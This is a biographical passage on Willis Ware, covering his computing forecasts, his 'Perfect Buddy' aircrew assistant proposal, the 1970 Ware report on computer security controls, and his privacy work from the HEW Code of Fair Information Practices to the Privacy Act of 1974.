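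Ware expected skills to become obsolete so quickly that professionals and administrators, as well as laborers, would retrain throughout their careers. He thought there would still be enough jobs, though perhaps not in the "right" places. He expected computers, which had caused the problem, to ease it by teaching people faster. He was right about the disruption but too hopeful about teaching by computer. He had suggested that students might finish school much sooner, but they did not, although computers did enter classrooms.

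The short passage on surveillance bears most directly on Ware's later career. He wrote that by 1975 the records a society needs to govern itself, including those on property, credit, legal status and licenses, would be on computers. Because computers could combine these files, "any agency that elects to do it" could carry out intensive surveillance of individuals. Such an agency would not need to collect new information. A license record reveals little on its own, but much more once it is matched with a person's debts and court cases. Ware warned that the result might go beyond "simple invasion of privacy", but he proposed no safeguards.

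Ware was soon proved right when, in 1977, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare began comparing lists of welfare recipients with federal payroll files to look for fraud. By then, he had helped write rules for such records.

### Where the forecast failed

Ware's largest errors concerned weather and war. He thought that computer models would teach scientists how to control the weather, although he doubted that they would have enough energy to do it. If they did, a "Weather Central" would publish an annual schedule of rain and snow, and the deserts of Nevada and California could become farmland. Nobody has come close to controlling the weather like this. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz had already shown in 1963 why even detailed long-range forecasts might be impossible. In some simple models of moving air, tiny differences at the start grow until two forecasts no longer resemble each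 other, and a faster computer can only delay this.

He was less sure about war. He suggested that near the end of the century, once each side could model the world's politics and economies in detail, they might fight by manipulating each other's economy or weather instead of using weapons. In the extreme case, each side would pit its model of the enemy against the enemy's model of it. States now use sanctions and cyberattacks, but these have accompanied traditional warfare rather than replaced it.

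Both forecasts depended on modeling. Ware had good evidence that computers would become faster and cheaper, and he assumed that models of the atmosphere or of a society would improve along with them. His claim that "we are solving the programming problem" was also premature. By the mid-1980s, millions of people used computers without writing programs, as he had expected, but software was still slow and expensive to produce.

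Rich wrote in his tribute that Ware had predicted the effects of the digital revolution "with remarkable accuracy". That is fair for Ware's forecasts about networks, home computers and surveillance, but the tribute omits his less accurate ones about the weather and the end of war.

### The Perfect Buddy

Fifteen years later, Ware made a narrower proposal, for an artificial-intelligence (AI) assistant for aircrews. He presented it to the Air Force Studies Board, which advised the command responsible for developing new systems. A note in his memoir dates the meeting to November 1981, but a letter he wrote in 1984 gives February 5, 1982. He called the assistant the "Perfect Buddy", meaning a friend who is ready to help but does not intrude.

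Ware started from the crew's workload, which he described as a list of mental tasks whose order of importance keeps changing. The pilot may have to avoid an obstacle at one moment and search for threats or a target the next. The crew can handle almost every task in a quiet phase of flight but may manage only the few most urgent ones under attack, so the boundary between their work and the machine's has to move during the mission. The buddy would need to track this boundary, take over necessary tasks that the crew could not reach, and return them whenever the crew wanted them back.

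To do this, it would have to understand what the crew meant. Ware distinguished between statements of intent and statements of purpose, using the example of a sight mounted on a pilot's helmet. The sight shows that the pilot intends to do something in a certain direction, but not why he is looking there. He might want to aim the radar, point a laser at a target or check a landmark for navigation, and each purpose calls for a different response from the aircraft.

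Single-word voice commands would not solve this, because they only replace buttons and switches. Ware wanted the crew to speak in simple sentences, such as an instruction to avoid the ground, which the system would interpret according to the situation. He thought this required the system to understand language, not just recognize speech. The Air Force was already funding research on sensors, data processing and the links between them, but he thought it had neglected the "cerebral cortex" that would coordinate them.

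The briefing attracted little attention at first. Ware mentioned the idea to Robert Kahn of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in December 1982 and sent him the paper in January 1983. DARPA soon had a similar program, the Pilot's Associate. When Ware learned of it, he urged the Air Force's chief scientist for systems development to secure a major part of the work.

In his 1984 letter, Ware said he had no direct evidence that his paper had led to the program, but assumed that it "had some influence". In his memoir, he said only that the timing suggested it might have. The dates are consistent with this, but DARPA could also have reached the idea independently.

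### The National Academy of Engineering

The National Academy of Engineering elected Ware a member in 1985, citing his "pioneering contributions to computer technology", from the development of machines and systems to engineering for national security and civilian uses.

Ware told Walden that he had chaired or served on some 30 boards and committees of the National Research Council, which conducts studies for the national academies. Rich put the number at more than 30. Many of these groups advised the Air Force, and Ware spent part of many summers at studies in Woods Hole, on Cape Cod. Others dealt with civilian agencies, including one he chaired that reviewed the Social Security Administration's plans to modernize its computer systems.

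## Computer security and personal privacy, 1967–2013

Until the 1960s, an organization could protect secrets in a computer much as it protected secrets on paper, by locking the room. The machine usually ran one job at a time, and after a classified job the operators could clear the memory and take away the tapes. Time-sharing removed this protection because the machine held several users' programs and data at once, and some users worked at distant terminals over lines that an outsider might tap. The computer itself had to identify each user and control what that user could see.

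Ware recalled in his memoir that he, Robert Patrick, Pat Haverty and others at RAND had been discussing the danger since the late 1950s. The country was coming to depend on computers, and they doubted that the installed systems could protect themselves or their data against attack.

### The Atlantic City session

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, gave them a way to raise the subject in public. It had built a time-sharing system with a full set of access controls on a UNIVAC 494 computer, serving terminals at its Maryland headquarters and around the world. Ware knew the system in detail, and the agency was willing to let one of its staff give a paper about it. Ware offered the Spring Joint Computer Conference a complete session and chaired it in Atlantic City in April 1967.

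Ware opened the session by surveying the weak points in a shared computer, and Bernard Peters of the NSA described security safeguards for such a system. Ware then compared military and civilian needs. In *System Implications of Information Privacy*, his RAND colleagues Petersen and Turn (1967) covered countermeasures such as single-use passwords and shielding against stray radio signals. They thought engineers could make the cost proportional to the amount of protection an owner wanted. The session ended with a panel of three people who had experience with working systems.

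In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, Ware (1967) followed information from the files to the user's terminal and listed the ways it could leak. An operator could load a doctored version of the control program. A maintenance engineer tracing a fault could learn how the software protections worked, then rewire the machine to bypass them. A printer ribbon might need to be destroyed because it kept an impression of what it had printed.

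Ware used "security" for classified defense information and "privacy" for any other information that needed protection, including company secrets. He found that both needed similar equipment, such as circuits to keep one program out of another's memory. The main differences were in law and discipline. A user with a security clearance who received someone else's secret at his terminal had a duty to report it, just as he would return a classified paper he found in a hallway. The designer of a commercial network could not count on users to do the same, especially if they came from many companies. A military installation also had a security officer responsible for its safeguards, whereas a businessman might have to trust the manufacturer not to have left a hidden way into the software.

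Ware suggested treating the level of protection as an engineering trade-off. If a customer list is worth $10,000 to a rival company, the owner needs only to make stealing it cost more than that. This works well for trade secrets but less well for personal records, because the organization that pays for the protection may lose little from a leak that badly harms the person described. Ware noted that existing laws might be inadequate, but he did not yet propose rights for that person.

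### The St. Louis contractor and the task force

A defense contractor in St. Louis used an expensive IBM computer for classified work on a fighter aircraft. To help pay for the machine, the company asked the Department of Defense for permission to also run unclassified jobs, which local businesses would submit from remote terminals. The department's security directives prohibited such shared systems, so the request required a policy decision.

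Ware's memoir gives this request as the reason for the study that followed. The preface to the resulting report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), describes wider pressure. Government installations were buying more shared systems, and a group of security administrators had sent the department a position paper asking it to act. In June 1967, a defense official asked the department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to form a task force. It was formed by October under the authority of the Defense Science Board, which advised the department on technical matters. Ware chaired it, and its members came from the NSA, the Central Intelligence Agency, universities and industry.

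The task force divided the threats into three classes:

- **Accidental disclosure.** A fault in the equipment or software, or a mistake by the staff, passes information to the wrong person.
- **Deliberate penetration.** An intruder may only listen, by tapping a line or recording the equipment's radio emissions, or may enter the system and interfere with it.
- **Physical attack.** A mob, for example, might assault the installation. The task force left this class outside its study.

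An intruder could enter a system through a "trap door", an entry point that bypassed its controls. Programmers often created trap doors to make authorized changes easier, intending to close them before the system went into use. An intruder could also connect an illegal terminal to a legitimate user's line, intercept the user's sign-off message, and continue the session as that user.

The task force concluded that a secure system needed suitable hardware, protected communication lines and buildings, reliable staff and strict procedures as well as software safeguards. Users would have to prove their identity, and the computer would compare their clearance and their need to know with the restrictions on each file. It would log every session and every refused request. A test program, running as an ordinary user, would regularly try to break the rules. If it succeeded, the system would withhold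 information from everyone until the staff had dealt with the fault. Before a system went into service, people who had neither designed nor operated it should try to break in.

If the computer displayed "access denied" when a user requested a secret file, the user would learn that the file existed, so the task force wanted a reply such as "File not found". But a user might then try to create a file with the same name, and the computer would have to reject it, which would also reveal the secret file. One solution was to add a code for each user to the file names, so that no two users' files could have the same name.

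The task force distinguished between closed and open systems. In a closed system, every user had a clearance and worked at a guarded terminal over protected lines. An open system also served people without clearances, at unguarded terminals. The task force concluded that existing technology could make a closed system acceptably secure but could not secure an open one. It thought it unwise to put classified information in an open system unless the owner accepted a significant risk of accidental disclosure.

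Part of the reason was the size of operating systems, the programs that run the computer and contain many of its safeguards. Nobody could test every combination of conditions, so nobody could rule out an undiscovered loophole. The danger was also greater when users could write new programs, because they had far more ways to find a loophole than users who could only run a few fixed ones.

This ruled out the contractor's original plan for St. Louis, which was to run classified and unclassified work on the machine at the same time. The task force did allow a computer to alternate between closed and open operation if the staff removed all classified information in between. It also urged the department to lift its general ban, because designers needed experience with secure shared systems.

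At about the same time, a RAND team tested the defenses of an installation, apparently the St. Louis one, with the owner's knowledge, and got in. According to Ware, the team offered ARPA a choice of putting a message on every terminal, crashing the system or informing the installation, and ARPA chose the last.

### Authorship and dates of the Ware report

The report, soon known as the Ware report, was a joint work. Ware wrote the first draft, Thomas Chittenden of the NSA rewrote the whole document, and Ware then wrote the final version. Two panels supplied most of the policy and technical recommendations. Arthur Bushkin and Ware drafted an appendix that set out the military's access rules in a formal language, and Bushkin and Robert Balzer completed it.

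Ware's memoir dates the formal presentation to January 1970, although his covering memorandum is dated February 11. The Pentagon classified the report as confidential, even though the task force thought all its information could be found in a well-stocked technical library. The concern was that readers would take the report for official policy.

In a short online note, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, Ware (2000) recalled that the Defense Science Board report stayed classified for nine years, until RAND republished it in 1979. According to his more precise foreword to that reissue, ARPA's successor declassified the report on October 10, 1975, and RAND reissued it in October 1979 because few people outside the defense world had been able to obtain it.

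The report's influence was greatest in defense. The Air Force followed it with two studies that planned further research, and the NSA sponsored years of workshops. These led to the "Orange Book" of 1983, which set criteria for judging the security of computer systems, and to related standards known as the Rainbow Series. CERIAS (2013), a security research center at Purdue University, called the report's link to the series "somewhat indirect". Businesses responded more slowly. Ware (1980), in *Security and Privacy in the 80s*, recalled that they began to worry only after fires, bombings and sprinkler systems had damaged some computers.

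### The HEW committee

Security that keeps outsiders away from records does not stop the organization holding them from misusing them. Ware (1970), in *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls*, saw this problem in commercial data banks. He argued that government might have to regulate them, because they had no trade body to police them and an operator might not know or care what clients did with the data.

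Elliot Richardson, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), had a similar worry about government. His department held vast amounts of personal information, and Congress had been discussing whether to make the Social Security number a universal identifier. A single number would make it much easier to combine files, the danger Ware had described in 1966. In 1972, Richardson set up the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems and invited Ware to join as an expert on security.

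Ware attributed becoming chair to "a series of events" but did not explain further. In an online message, Ware (2000) called the committee his first real experience of a highly political situation. He told Walden that the Secretary of Commerce had asked him to chair it, but this was a slip, since the committee belonged to HEW.

In his memoir, Ware also misdates the committee's report, HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), to 1972. He sent the report to Richardson's successor, Caspar Weinberger, with a letter dated June 25, 1973 (Ware 1973), and the department published it that July.

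The report's best-known part is the Code of Fair Information Practices, which has five rules. Suppose a welfare office's computer record shows that a woman earns $300 a month, when she really earns $200. The table paraphrases the rules listed in EPIC's *Willis Ware* in plain words and applies them to her record.

| Rule | Effect on the woman's record |
|---|---|
| No organization may keep a secret system of personal records. | The office must let the public know that it keeps such files. |
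| People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the organization uses it. | She can learn that the record shows $300 and that this figure determines her payments. |
| People must be able to prevent the use of their information for a new purpose without their consent. | She can stop the office from giving the record to a credit bureau. |
| People must be able to correct their records. | She can have the figure changed to $200. |
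| Organizations must make sure their data are reliable enough for the intended use, and take precautions against misuse. | The office must check incomes carefully enough to base payments on them, and keep staff from browsing the files. |

Only the rule on reliability and misuse directly concerns computer security. An office with excellent passwords and locks could still break the other four rules.

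### Who created the Code

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) credits Ware with conceiving the Code, but Ware gave most of the credit to others in a 1993 talk, which he reprinted in his memoir. He had checked his recollections with David Martin, the committee's executive director, and John Fanning, a government official who had helped with the work.

By this account, Martin proposed the idea to Ware one Friday night, as a set of rules for the relationship between record keepers and the people in their records. Ware presented it to the committee the next morning, probably December 16, 1972. They were meeting in a government building and were amused that the guard had made them all give their Social Security numbers.

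Members suggested rules, and Layman Allen, a law professor, wrote them on a board. One proposal would have required record keepers to notify everyone who had received information that later proved wrong, but the committee judged this far too much work. Ware and Martin left for an hour or so and returned to find about a dozen rules. Both were dismayed at how complicated the list had become.

Over the next few months, Martin and his deputy, Carole Parsons, cut the list down, probably in consultation with Ware. During a conversation among the three of them, a visitor remarked that their rules resembled a code of fair labor practices, and Martin then came up with the name "Code of Fair Information Practices".

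Ware's account is the better evidence, because he had consulted Martin and claimed less credit than others gave him. Some of the confusion may come from a RAND paper Ware published in 1973 under the same title as the committee's report. In his tribute, Rich attributed the committee's rules to Ware's "paper".

### The Privacy Act and the commission

Congress passed the Privacy Act the following year. The *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* counts the HEW report among the more significant influences on it, alongside years of congressional hearings. Under the act, a federal agency that asks for personal information must state its legal authority, how it will use the information and whether people have to answer (Creative Computing, 1976). People can also inspect and copy their records and have errors corrected.

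The Code's rule on new uses survived only in a weaker form. An agency can disclose a record without consent for a "routine use". The agency defines these uses itself, but it must publish them, and each must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the information. Agencies relied on this exception to compare computer files, as HEW did in its 1977 search for welfare fraud.

The Act also created the seven-member Privacy Protection Study Commission. President Gerald Ford appointed Ware, who served as its vice chair. Rich's tribute reverses the order of events by stating that the commission led to the Act, and it lists the commission among the committees that Ware led.

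The Privacy Protection Study Commission worked for two years and three months, held public hearings and sent its report, *Personal Privacy in an Information Society*, to President Jimmy Carter on July 12, 1977. The report has chapters on credit, banking, insurance, employment, medical care and mailing lists, as well as government records. Ware considered it the most complete analysis of private-sector practices at the time.

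### Criticism and recent use of the Act

A common criticism of the Privacy Act is that it covers federal agencies but not most private companies. According to EPIC, the HEW committee had wanted a comprehensive law. Ware came to favor a narrower approach. In *Computer Privacy and Computer Security* (1974), he proposed one broad law for the public sector and specific laws for private-sector problems as they became known.

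This is defensible, since banks, hospitals and mailing-list companies use records differently, and one set of detailed rules might suit none of them. But it leaves people without protection until lawmakers notice a problem and act on it. In his 2008 memoir, Ware wrote that the private sector had become an equal, if not the dominant, part of the privacy problem, which strengthens the critics' case.

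He had also seen a limit in the Code's focus on records. In *Information Policy*, Ware (1982) expected the new problems of the 1980s to come from systems that handled personal information for purposes other than record keeping. An electronic mail service, for example, carries people's private messages, though its purpose is not to keep files on them.

In 2025, the Act became central to disputes over the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration body whose staff sought access to records across the government. Unions and other groups sued several agencies. One case concerned the Social Security Administration, which had been part of HEW in Richardson's time. The Act lets an agency's employees see records they need for their duties, and the two sides disagreed over whether the DOGE staff needed the records they sought. A federal judge in Maryland restricted their access,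 but in June 2025 the Supreme Court suspended her order while the case continued. In January 2026, the government corrected its earlier statements to the court and disclosed that team members had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved.

### Later work, honors and death

The Computer Security Act of 1987 created a board to advise the government on computer security and privacy. Ware was its first chair and held the post for eleven years. Much of the debate in that period was about encryption, which businesses and private citizens wanted to use freely but many defense officials wanted to restrict. Rotenberg, writing for EPIC, credited Ware with helping to loosen the controls. Ware was an adviser to and friend of EPIC, so this judgment is not neutral, and many other people took part in the debate.

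In 1994, Ware joined a National Research Council committee on cryptography policy. Its 1996 report recommended that the government relax export controls on encryption and not restrict its use within the United States. He had earlier served on the council committee that wrote *Computers at Risk*, a study of computer security. He also chaired a council committee on security at the Department of Energy.

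In the 1990s Ware also returned to the subject of personal records. In a study of medical record keeping, he argued that organizations should be accountable for how they used patients' data, and recommended legal and procedural changes. In the same decade he studied the national information infrastructure, the networks and computers on which government and business had come to rely, and its vulnerability to attack and other disruption.

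Most of his honors for this work came late in life. He received the National Computer System Security Award in 1989 and the Kristian Beckman Award of the international computing federation IFIP in 1999. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, gave him a Pioneer Award. EPIC honored him for lifetime achievement in 2012, and the National Cyber Security Hall of Fame inducted him in 2013.

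In his last years, Ware was in poor health and no longer had an internet connection at home, so he sent EPIC his news by fax. One message ended, "Take care and keep going for privacy." He died on November 22, 2013, at 93.
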